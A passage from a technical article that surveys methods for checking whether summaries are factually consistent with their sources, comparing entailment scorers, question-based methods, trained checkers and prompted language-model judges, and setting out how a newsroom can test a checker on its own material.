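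None of the edits used to create FactCC's training data removes a "may". The "helped" version is otherwise nearly a copy of the source, and undamaged copies were always labeled consistent in training, so FactCC would probably approve it. FactCC misclassifies heavily reworded summaries (*A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization*, 2022), so it might well reject the full rewrite. That would wrongly rank the "helped" version above the full rewrite, as often happens with embeddings.

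*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) objects that it is hard to simulate every type of error, but developers can add the types they notice. *InFi-Check* (2026) includes one that closely matches the harbour case, changing a prediction that film takings in 2023 "should still reach" \$9 billion into a statement that they "reached" it.

#### A table of sentence scores

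Length is another difficulty. Entailment datasets mostly pair single sentences, while a summary has to be checked against a whole article. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed the earlier poor results to this mismatch, and used an entailment model to score every source sentence against every summary sentence.

| Summary sentence | Score against the harbour sentence | Score against the release sentence | Highest |
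|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrested five men after the harbour robbery. | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Police said two of the men helped to plan the robbery. | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Two of the five men are still in custody. | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The simplest way to combine the scores in the table is to take the highest score for each summary sentence and average them, which gives 0.49 here. SummaCConv, the version with the best published results, replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all of a sentence's scores before averaging across the summary. It had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections, 5 points higher than earlier methods.

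The custody sentence gets the lowest score, even below the unsupported "helped" sentence, because it needs both source sentences together.

#### Both directions for a paraphrase

A paraphrase also has to entail its source. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, needed such a test to decide whether two annotators writing in their own words had recorded the same finding. They multiply the probabilities for the two directions and take the square root, an idea that researchers had already used to evaluate translations and detect paraphrases:

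$$\text{score}(a,b) = \sqrt{P(a \text{ entails } b) \times P(b \text{ entails } a)}$$

If either probability is 0, the score is 0. An ordinary average would give 0.5 to a pair with perfect entailment in one direction and none in the other.

| Rewording | Source entails claim | Claim entails source | Two-way score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| "Helped" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
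| Short version | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The full rewrite correctly scores highest, but the claim with a fair omission scores lower than the false claim. Checkers should therefore score a summary only on whether the source supports it.

A general language model can supply the same probabilities. The prompt asks whether $a$ entails $b$, and the program compares how likely the model is to continue with "yes" or "no":

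$$P(a \text{ entails } b) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

In tests on medical terms and definitions, Wullschleger and colleagues found entailment models a reasonable compromise between embeddings, which confused similar but distinct concepts, and language models, which took too much computing when there were many pairs. The entailment models needed care with longer texts. They also have to run once for each pair in each direction, so comparing 1,000 texts with each other takes 999,000 runs, against 1,000 for an embedding model.

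### Questions and answers

QAGS, the method behind the news collection of the same name, turns the comparison into a quiz. It picks out likely answers in the summary, mostly names and noun phrases, and generates a question for each. It then answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and scores how many words the two answers share. For the "helped" claim, the questions might be these:

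| Question | Answer from the claim | Answer from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Who made a statement about the robbery? | Police | Police |
| When did police make the statement? | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| How many of the arrested men helped to plan the robbery? | Two | Two |

All the answers match, so the claim gets a perfect score. The method would have detected "three of the five men", because the last pair of answers would have differed. But to detect "helped", the program would have to generate a question about whether it is certain that the men helped, and a generator that starts from noun phrases is unlikely to do so.

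The last question also assumes that some of the men helped. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) point out that errors in a summary can carry over into the questions in this way. They also object that one answer may contain several facts. If the answer to "when" is "following Amazon's record number of sales", a mismatch doesn't show whether the company, the timing or the record is wrong.

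QuestEval, a later method, also generates questions from the source, so it can detect what a summary leaves out. This wouldn't help much here, because if the question is "Who may have helped to plan the robbery?", the answer in both texts is still two of the five men.

### Scorers trained for the job

AlignScore is a single model trained on several tasks that involve comparing two texts. It scores each summary sentence against chunks of the source, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores over the summary. A chunk that contains both the arrests and the releases can support the custody sentence, which SummaC's table couldn't do, but the problem returns if the two facts are pages apart and fall in different chunks.

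MiniCheck is a small model trained to check every fact in a claim, even when the evidence is scattered across the source. GPT-4 wrote claims for its training data, including realistic but faulty ones and ones that can only be checked against several source sentences together. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that the 770-million-parameter version was as accurate as GPT-4 at a 400th of the cost. Whether it catches a lost hedge depends on how many lost hedges GPT-4 wrote into the training data. The model gives a score without an explanation, so the only way to find out is to test it on claims that have lost a hedge.

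In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared such scorers with prompted language models on four collections of labelled summaries, including FaithBench. They ran each checker on whole summaries and on the single claims that another model had split them into. The figures are average balanced accuracies, and those for the language models come from the better prompt.

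| Checker | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large version | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini-high | 72.1% | 76.2% |

Splitting improved the two small scorers, but the bigger models scored lower with it. The language models had different prompts in the two columns, so splitting may not fully explain their lower scores. Still, it makes sense that a small model does better with one fact at a time, while a large one can use the context that splitting removes.

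A scorer can also check a summary while it is being written. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained an entailment model with a billion parameters to judge unfinished sentences. A fragment passes if some sensible ending would make it a sentence the source supports. "Two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery" passes, but the model should reject it as soon as the next word is "helped". The summarising program can then choose another word.

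They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged fragments that are unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported fragments that are flagged) by the same formula as BERTScore's $F$. On fragments of edited news summaries from SummEdits, their model scored 78.1 and MiniCheck scored 72.9. The comparison puts MiniCheck at a slight disadvantage because its developers trained it on complete claims rather than fragments.

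### Prompting a general language model

The most direct method is to give a language model the source and the claim and ask whether the source supports everything in the claim. The model can read a whole article, combine information from distant sentences and explain its answer. However, it can fail to report small changes in wording, such as a dropped "may", that make the claim more certain than its source.

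Kwon (2026) tested such checkers in *FACTWASH*, using notes that AI systems store about earlier conversations. In one example, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" became a note that Alice had been elevated to administrator status. Kwon gave 44 real notes and their sources to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked whether each note would mislead a later reader. The model missed 14 of the 20 notes that Kwon had labelled misleading, often explaining that the note preserved the "core fact". The larger Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10.

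A simple program that looked mainly for lost hedges, attributions, negations and conditions missed only one of the 20 misleading notes, though about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. The results reversed on another set with deliberately unusual wording. Haiku caught 92% of the misleading notes in that set, while the program caught 58% because its word lists didn't include expressions such as "scuttlebutt" or "my sense is".

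The sets are small, and Kwon built the program, was the only labeller and tried only one wording of the question. The failure is still easy to believe, since the harbour claim also keeps the "core fact" of two men and a planned robbery.

Asking directly about certainty should help. A rubric in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about certainty, including whether the summary overstates a conclusion by leaving out words such as "may". Another option is to split the task between a model and ordinary code. Kwon had a model examine one sentence at a time and quote any words that hedged or attributed the statement, then used code for the comparison. On expert-labelled sentences, the model recognised 79% of those with a hedge, while a word list recognised 62%.

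#### Splitting the claim

The model can also split the claim into simple statements and check each one, as in the element-by-element procedure. With the "helped" claim, the statement about planning fails and the others pass, which shows which part of the claim to examine.

Splitting a claim into smaller statements can introduce errors. If the claim correctly contains "may have helped" but the model splits off "two of the men helped", the checker will reject a good claim because of its own error. To prevent this, *TriQua* (2026) includes a prompt for rejecting any split-off statement that has lost a "might", a "could" or a condition.

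#### Describing the errors

Marking a statement as failed doesn't show which part is wrong, so Peisakhovsky and colleagues ask for a description of each error in plain words. In one of their examples, a summary says that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were both 39, and the description explains that Armstrong was 38 according to the text. For the harbour claim, an editor could correct the sentence using only this description: "The claim states that the two men helped, but police said only that they may have."

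#### Answering a rubric

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no checks, such as whether every number matches and whether the claim is as certain as the source. It makes the standard explicit and requires the model to check certainty, if that is on the list. A claim usually has to pass every check, so each added check increases the chance of rejecting a good claim.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4 reached 82.4% accuracy on SummEdits. In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) suspected that many of the edits in SummEdits were too easy to detect, because a model that rewrites a whole summary tends to make several obvious changes. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus choose one stretch of a correct summary, write a replacement that the source didn't support, and explain the error. They then removed edits that simply changed a date or number or swapped a word for its antonym. This left 2,121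 inconsistent summaries, to which they added 2,120 consistent ones from SummEdits.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best accuracy, 73.7%. It caught only 54% of the inconsistent summaries, so its overall accuracy implies that it passed about 94% of the consistent ones. AlignScore and MiniCheck scored 57.4% and 60.0%, not far above guessing. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, caught 87% of the inconsistent summaries, but its overall accuracy of 53.7% implies that it passed only about 20% of the consistent ones.

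The benchmark also tests explanations. A checker scores 0 if it misses an inconsistent summary, and 1, 0.5 or 0 if it detects one, depending on the quality of its explanation. Claude 3 Opus had the best average score, 0.49, and caught 67% of the errors. Thorat and colleagues analysed 350 faulty explanations and found that 45.4% cited an unrelated part of the text as the error. Correctly rejecting a summary is therefore weak evidence that the checker found the real error. More than 20 language models all missed the same 60 inconsistent summaries, some of which had subtle shifts in meaning like the change from "may have helped" to "helped".

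#### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues improved results on FaithBench by adding human-annotated summaries to the prompt. To judge one of the ten summaries of an article, FaithJudge gives the language model the article and the other nine summaries with their human annotations. These annotations show which words were at fault, which source passages they relate to, and whether the annotators called the problem unwanted, benign or questionable.

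With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best result without the annotated examples, which came from the same model. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. These counts exclude benign and questionable cases, which it classified unreliably.

Different models often make the same mistake with an article, so the nine annotated summaries may nearly reveal the answer to the judge. If three of them had dropped the same "may" and annotators had marked it, the judge could check the new summary for the same omission. This is fine for ranking new summarising models on a fixed set of articles, which is FaithJudge's purpose, but an editor working with a new article has no annotated summaries of it to give the judge.

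#### Listing every error

Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested whether models could find and describe all the errors in a summary. Their benchmark has 1,405 summaries, of which 1,121 contain at least one error. GPT-4o matched each model's descriptions with the human ones nearly as people would.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.67. It missed about a third of the errors, and about a third of the errors it reported weren't real. Averaged over four models, free step-by-step reasoning scored 0.60 and claim splitting 0.55. Common false alarms included reports of omissions, although the prompt limited the check to what was in the summary. A judge that makes this mistake would reject the short version of the harbour sentence.

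The models missed more faulty summaries when the prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict than when it asked for a list of errors and a program counted any non-empty list as a "no". Listing errors probably makes a model read more thoroughly.

#### Models of 2026

Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested in these studies. *DocScope* (2026) compared judgments of factual consistency by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with human labels, in questions about long documents. Each model agreed with the labels about 91% of the time, with a kappa between 0.77 and 0.79. The human annotators agreed with the majority 92% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and *DocScope* calls the task largely saturated for the strongest models.

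Models can still miss small edits that make a summary inconsistent with its source. In October 2026, in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 146 summaries of chats and meetings from SummEdits, half of them consistent. When simply asked for a verdict, the model missed 24% of the inconsistent summaries. They then replaced this request with rubrics of general checks, all of which a summary had to pass.

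| Instructions | Consistent summaries passed | Inconsistent summaries caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91.1% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 80.2% |

The longer rubrics made the judge stricter without making it better at telling the two groups apart. An editor may still want a stricter judge if publishing an error is worse than rechecking a good summary.

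The drop in faithful texts passed was much larger on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and news summaries with human labels. With ten checks, the judge passed only 41.2% of the faithful texts, compared with 80.6% for a simple verdict, and caught 7 percentage points more of the faulty ones. Part of this drop came from the rule that one "no" fails the text. When the judge was given the same ten checks in a single paragraph to weigh as a whole, it passed 75.0% of the faithful texts.

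Labelled examples helped more than careful wording did. After Claude Opus 5.5 had revised the RAGTruth rubric with 48 labelled texts in view, the share of other faithful texts that passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, and the judge caught nearly as many errors as before. Asgari and colleagues then asked Opus to review the improved rubric for gaps and ambiguities, without labels. It removed the exceptions that the labels had taught it, and the share fell back to 46.4%. It seems unwise to let a model tidy up a rubric unless someone tests the new version on labelled cases. (All the judges and reviewers in the study were Claude models, so other families may behave differently.)

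Facts learned in training can also bias a prompted judge's verdicts, as Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. This weakness needs its own test.

### Combining scores over a long text

A checker that works sentence by sentence or claim by claim needs a rule for turning many scores into one. Averages are still common. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by the mean entailment probability of their sentences and by the share of sentences above 0.5. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) splits a summary into $K$ claims, $a_1$ to $a_K$, and computes the share that the conversation supports:

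$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{K}$$

These figures are useful for comparing summarising programs but are a poor basis for approving a particular summary. If a report on the robbery makes 20 claims and the only unsupported one is that two named men helped to plan it, the report still scores 0.95.

Taking the lowest score instead enforces the rule that one unsupported statement fails the summary, but it also multiplies the checker's own mistakes. In the manual check for *Averaging Bias*, the most accurate of the five judges disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences. Suppose that a judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences, independently of each other. A faithful summary of eight sentences then passes with a probability of

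$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43,$$

and one of 20 sentences with a probability of only 0.12.

Published comparisons can hide the difference between the two rules. *Averaging Bias* warns that a checker that averages can top a ranking without being any better at finding errors, because annotators who label whole summaries sometimes forgive a single bad sentence.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a program that splits a text into claims and compares each claim with source chunks of several sizes. It flags the whole text if it finds, with high confidence, that the source contradicts even one claim. The different chunk sizes should help when the evidence covers several sentences, and the program records which passage it used for each claim. It beat methods with similar computing needs on three of four benchmarks.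 But it might not flag the "helped" claim, because the source doesn't contradict it.

A low score can also trigger a second check. If a stronger model reviews every rejected sentence and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms, the share of supported sentences wrongly rejected falls from 10% to 1%, and a faithful summary of 20 sentences passes 82% of the time. But the second check will let some real errors through. If each check independently catches 80% of errors, the two together catch only 64%. The first check should therefore be strict, even if it raises many false alarms.

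### Costs and a choice for each job

The table compares the work involved in checking a three-sentence summary against a 40-sentence article.

| Method | Work | Length of source | What it gives besides a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 3 runs of a small model | About a page; BERT can't take more | Nothing |
| SummaC | 120 runs of a small model | Any, one sentence at a time | The best-matching source sentence |
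| QAGS | Generating the questions, then two answers to each | Limited by the answering model | The answers that differ |
| AlignScore | 3 runs for each chunk | Any, in chunks | The best-matching chunk |
| MiniCheck | 3 runs, or more if the article needs splitting | Any, in chunks | Nothing |
| Prompted language model | 1 long run | A whole article, often a whole report | A written reason, which may be wrong |

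Small models suit jobs with millions of pairs, and they can run on a newsroom's own computers, which keeps unpublished articles private. For a few thousand pairs, the price of a strong model is no longer much of an obstacle. In the *DocScope* tests, judging cost 1.6 to 3.2 cents per question, or \$16 to \$32 per 1,000. Kwon's 400 one-sentence questions to Claude Haiku 4.5 cost 16 cents in total.

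For a single sentence and its source, the best choice is a strong language model told to list every difference in meaning and to check numbers, roles, certainty and attribution specifically. If the rewording has to be a full paraphrase, the model should be asked separately whether the source supports the rewording and whether the rewording supports the source. For large batches, an entailment model can do the first pass in whichever of these directions matter. The doubtful pairs should then go to the stronger model, along with every pair in which only one text contains a hedge. A word list is good enough for finding hedges, as long as a lack of matches isn't treated as proof that there are none.

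A news article and its summary fit easily into one prompt, so there is no need to split the article and risk separating the evidence. For each sentence of the summary, the judge should quote the supporting passage and describe anything unsupported. The prompt should ask for these descriptions before the verdict and state that omissions don't count as errors. Three or four checks for errors the newsroom has made are better than ten general ones. An editor should then read the quoted passages, because the judge can detect a real error but attribute it to the wrong words.

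For long documents, a checker should split the summary into claims that keep their hedges and attributions, then search the source for passages that bear on each claim, including any that might contradict it. It should check each claim against both short and long passages, and a stronger model should recheck the rejected claims with more of the surrounding text. The results should give the number of unsupported claims and list each one with its passages. They can also include an average score, but a summary with a confirmed error shouldn't pass because its other claims are supported.

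## Testing a checker before relying on it

A checker's published accuracy is measured on other people's texts, and two checkers with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Before relying on a checker, a team should use its own texts to check that the score falls when an edit changes the facts and stays the same when an edit changes only the wording.

A test needs both edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it, because either kind is easy to handle alone. If a checker gives every claim 0.9, its score won't change when a synonym replaces a word, and a checker that rejects every claim will catch every dropped "may". For the harbour sentence, the score should barely change if "robbery" becomes "heist", but it should drop below the cut-off if "may have helped" becomes "helped". Small changes in score well away from the cut-off don't matter, because the verdict stays the same.

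*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers on 14 sets of human-labelled claims. On one set, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had nearly the reverse rates. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. On 5 of the 14 sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either of these two checkers were flagged by both.

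### Do scores follow the facts or the wording?

If the faithful summaries in a collection copy more from their sources, a checker can look accurate just by rewarding shared words. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested how far six checkers might depend on such cues. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, including shared word pairs, shared names, embedding similarity and the proportion of new words. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confidently right about it, hard if it was confidently wrong, and medium otherwise.

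All six checkers had their best AUROC on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC fell sharply on the hard ones, while MiniCheck, UniEval (a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality) and a prompted GPT-4o-mini fell less.

Some of this drop may come from bad labels. Suppose that 6% of the labels are wrong and that the classifier is really right 75% of the time, whether or not the label is. It will then seem to be wrong on

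$$0.25 \times 0.94 + 0.75 \times 0.06 = 28\%$$

of the summaries, and in 0.045/0.28, or 16%, of those cases the label is at fault. The hard group would contain far more wrong labels than the whole collection. Still, Godbole and Jia found the same pattern by simply sorting claims by shared wording. Among the summary sentences that copied most from their source, checkers caught only about half of the unsupported ones. Among those that copied least, they wrongly rejected more of the supported ones.

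The second experiment by Ramprasad and Wallace tests both requirements. They used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. A good checker should score the corrected version higher than the original. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in ways meant to preserve the facts, such as using synonyms, simplifying sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. These rewrites should hardly change the score.

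A checker's score should rise when an error is corrected and stay about the same when a rewrite is harmless. GPT-4o-mini came closest to meeting both requirements. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. Scores from SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore changed too much after harmless rewrites, and some checkers' scores changed more after these than after real corrections. Adding a sentence from the source often raised the score at least as much as fixing the error did, except with QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini.

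Averaging explains part of this. If a summary's two sentences score 0.9 and 0.2, adding a copied sentence that scores 1 raises the average from 0.55 to 0.70 and leaves the error in place. Even adding text with no factual content can raise some checkers' scores.

MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a claim a lower score when it was reworded with a negation, even though its meaning hadn't changed. One such rewrite changed a statement that an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to say that the author didn't realise it was not on that day. A newsroom using either checker should test whether the score changes when "may have helped" becomes "could not rule out".

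### When the source contradicts what the model remembers

Ramprasad and Wallace found that GPT-4o-mini had a weakness of its own. They tested it on Wikipedia claims paired with supporting documents, and on false versions of those claims paired with documents rewritten to support them. A judge that relies on the source should do equally well on both.

With the ordinary documents, GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. With the rewritten documents, where the unsupported summary was the true one, it did so in about 3% of cases. That is still rare, but the average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed, which makes it harder to find a cut-off that separates them.

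Stronger evidence comes from question answering. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to grade answers against a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. The models should then have passed any answer that matched the new reference. In one example, the new reference and the answer both named Lando Norris, but the model still marked the answer incorrect.

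| Judge | Loss with a plausible wrong reference | Loss with a random one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 to 22 points | 27 to 49 points |
| GPT-5 | 0 to 1.3 points | 0.4 to 2.8 points |

The ranges cover four collections of questions. Random swaps could be absurd, such as naming a little-known person who had never played football as the best goalkeeper, so plausible swaps are closer to what a checker would see in the news. When the swapped reference matched the answer in the judge's memory, the loss almost disappeared, which is good evidence that memory was the cause.

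Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its worst loss from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step helped with plausible swaps but raised its worst loss to 66 points. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost up to 49 points, while the version trained to reason lost up to 14.

*Task Matters* (2025) is more pessimistic. It reports cases where GPT-4o, acting as a judge, leaned towards its own knowledge, and warns that stronger models may make the problem worse, citing GPT-5.2's results when a text conflicts with what the model remembers. The GPT-5 figures in the table are more direct evidence because they measure judging itself. But they come from short reference answers, and a news article may not mention the surprising fact until its tenth paragraph. Any judge, even a recent one, is worth testing for this tendency to favour its own knowledge.

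### Harmless edits to summaries of long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless-edit test on 711 summaries of much longer texts: science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and groups of computer science papers. They tested MiniCheck, UniEval, AlignScore, two versions of SummaC, and BARTScore, which measures how likely a language model is to generate the summary from the source.

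Most of these checkers can't process a document that long at once, so a program used embeddings to find the source passages most similar to each summary sentence. The checker scored the sentence against only those passages, and the best scores were averaged, as in the simplest form of SummaC.

The seven edits were paraphrasing, simplifying, replacing words with synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, shortening, adding an unrelated source sentence, and rewriting with negations. The table gives average scores for four of them on the court judgments.

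| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, maximum | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, trained layer | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

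Scores from MiniCheck and UniEval stayed fairly steady except under negation. AlignScore's score fell by 0.14 when the only change was a paraphrase, which could easily turn a pass into a fail.

Scores changed most on the court judgments, less on the stories and least on the scientific papers. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that several scientific papers often repeat the same evidence, so the checker can still find a match for a reworded sentence. Summary length may also matter. The legal summaries averaged about 4 sentences, the story summaries 12 or 13, and the scientific ones 43. An average over 43 sentences changes less than an average over 4, even if the checker is equally erratic on each sentence.

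The unedited summaries also show why a cut-off doesn't carry over from one kind of text to another. MiniCheck gave them an average score of 0.84 for court judgments, 0.56 for stories and 0.32 for scientific papers. A cut-off of 0.5 would pass most of the court judgment summaries and probably fail most of the scientific paper summaries.

More context raised most scores. Lengthening the passages from one sentence to five raised AlignScore's average on the original legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64, but hardly changed SummaC's. The increase makes sense for legal arguments that run over several sentences. But the experiment included no summaries known to be unfaithful, so it can't show whether the extra context made AlignScore more accurate or only more lenient.

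The results for information-dense claims have the same limitation. Mujahid and colleagues called a claim dense if its embedding was close, on average, to those of all the sentences in the source, so a broad claim about a whole judgment would be denser than one about a particular hearing. Denser claims got lower scores on court judgments and, less clearly, on stories, but higher scores from many checkers on scientific papers. The checkers may struggle when the evidence is spread out, or broad claims in legal summaries may be wrong more often, but we can't tell which without human labels.

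### Were the harmless edits really harmless?

GPT-4o wrote all seven kinds of edit. Mujahid and colleagues checked them with an entailment model that compared each edited sentence with the original summary. The model flagged contradictions in at most about 5% of sentences for six of the edits, but in 54% to 68% for negation. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory by itself even if the rewritten summary as a whole keeps its meaning.

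The published example points to a simpler explanation. The original summary says that certain programs learn from observations of fluids, usually in large datasets. A checker should reject the "negated" version, which says that the programs do not learn from observations and that the datasets are usually small.

The drops in the table are about the right size for this explanation. The entailment model found contradictions in 56% of the negated legal sentences. If MiniCheck had given all of those 0 and scored the rest as before, its average would have been

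$$0.84 \times (1 - 0.56) = 0.37.$$

The actual average was 0.40. The same calculation for UniEval gives 0.36, compared with an actual average of 0.39. The match is looser for the stories, where MiniCheck's expected score is 0.18 and its actual score is 0.30. The calculation is therefore not conclusive, but a large part of the apparent weakness on negation may come from checkers correctly rejecting bad edits.

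The low contradiction rates for the other edits are only partly reassuring. Changing "may have helped" to "helped" goes beyond the original without contradicting it, so this check would miss that edit. The entailment model is also the same type of program as the one inside SummaC, and may miss the same errors. Ramprasad and Wallace's earlier study has a similar problem because they only spot-checked the model's rewrites. Their comparison with human corrections is still useful, since people made and labelled those corrections.

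Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked their edits more carefully in *Brittlebench*, a study of how rewording exam questions affects language models. A model judged samples of every type of edit, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest types. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edit kept all the crucial information. Romanou and colleagues warn that paraphrases written by a model may be unusually easy for other models because they standardize the language. A checker could therefore pass a test made entirely of machine paraphrases and still misjudge a human editor's rewording.

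It also helps to measure how much the wording changed, since a near-copy will keep its meaning without testing the checker. *perturber* (2026), a program that makes such edits, combines a model's verdict on meaning with edit distance, a count of changed characters. Its developers found that embedding similarity mostly repeated the model's verdict, while edit distance added new information.

### A test on your own material

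This procedure is for a newsroom, but it would suit most teams.

1. Collect natural cases. Take a random sample of the claims that the checker will have to judge, and use it to estimate how common changed claims are. If 5% are changed, a sample of 400 will contain only about 20, so add real errors from elsewhere, such as the newspaper's published corrections. Don't use the checker to find them, because it would then be tested only on errors that it can catch. A shortage of errors can ruin the estimates. Godbole and Jia tried correcting a checker's error counts for news summaries using texts from the most accurate writing program, which made few errors. The corrected error rates for other programs were wrong by 66 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 for the uncorrected ones.

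2. Add matched edits. Choose about 50 sound claims and write a harmless and a damaging version of each for every type of edit that matters, such as certainty, number, role, attribution, scope and negation. For certainty, the pair could be "possibly helped" and "certainly helped". Keep the amount of shared wording equal within each pair, as in the four-cell design, and include some full rewrites. People should write at least part of the set. Fair omissions belong in it too, since some judges wrongly reject them.

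3. Test for memory and position. Take an article that mentions a famous fact and change the fact throughout, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Lyon. A summary that says Lyon should now pass, and one that says Paris should fail. For long articles, put the evidence near the beginning in some cases and in the middle or at the end in others. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, found that prompted checkers remained sensitive to the order of the source's contents even when they could read all of it.

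4. Have people label everything under the rules for labelling summaries, including the edits that seem obvious. The labellers shouldn't know what the edit was meant to do or how the checker scored it. If they decide that a "harmless" edit changed the meaning, it moves to the other group.

5. Split the material by article and by author. All versions of a claim must go in the same part, or the test will contain near-copies of the examples used for tuning. Set the prompt and the cut-off on one part, then leave them alone and test on texts by other authors. If a summarising program writes the claims, treat each program as an author.

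6. Report both kinds of mistake for every type of edit, with a confidence interval and the number of cases. For the matched pairs, also report how often the checker passed the harmless version *and* rejected the damaging one. A checker that is right 80% of the time on each, independently, gets both right only 64% of the time.

The split by author matters because a checker can be good at judging one writer and poor at judging another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the model Gemma 4 31B grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Its balanced accuracy works out to 59% for one model's answers and 76% for the other's. These were exam answers rather than summaries, but nothing suggests that such differences would disappear with summaries.

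Confidence intervals show how little a small test proves. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If a checker catches 8 of 10 lost hedges, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. If it catches 40 of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%. The formula assumes independent cases, so a test with many claims from each article needs a different method. One option is to draw whole articles at random, with repeats, recalculate the rate each time and see how much it varies.

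### How many flags will be right?

Two rates from the test determine how much work the checker creates. Sensitivity is the share of changed claims it flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims it passes. Suppose both are 80%, and that 50 of 1,000 claims have changed their source's meaning.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 190 | 760 | 950 |
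| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flags are right, or 17%. On a test set with equal numbers of changed and sound claims, the same checker would be right in 80% of its flags. Nothing about the checker is different. There are just many more sound claims in ordinary work for it to get wrong. If $\pi$ is the share of changed claims, $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, the share of flags that are right is

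$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)}.$$

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found that tools that look for invented references in scientific papers wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of valid references. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 41% of the valid ones. If 20 of 1,000 references were bad, it would catch about 17 but also flag about 403 valid ones, so 4% of its flags would be right. Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 151 valid ones, and 11% of its flags would be right. Letting GPT-5.1 look references up in databases raised its catch rate to 97%, but also raised its false alarm rate to 48%.

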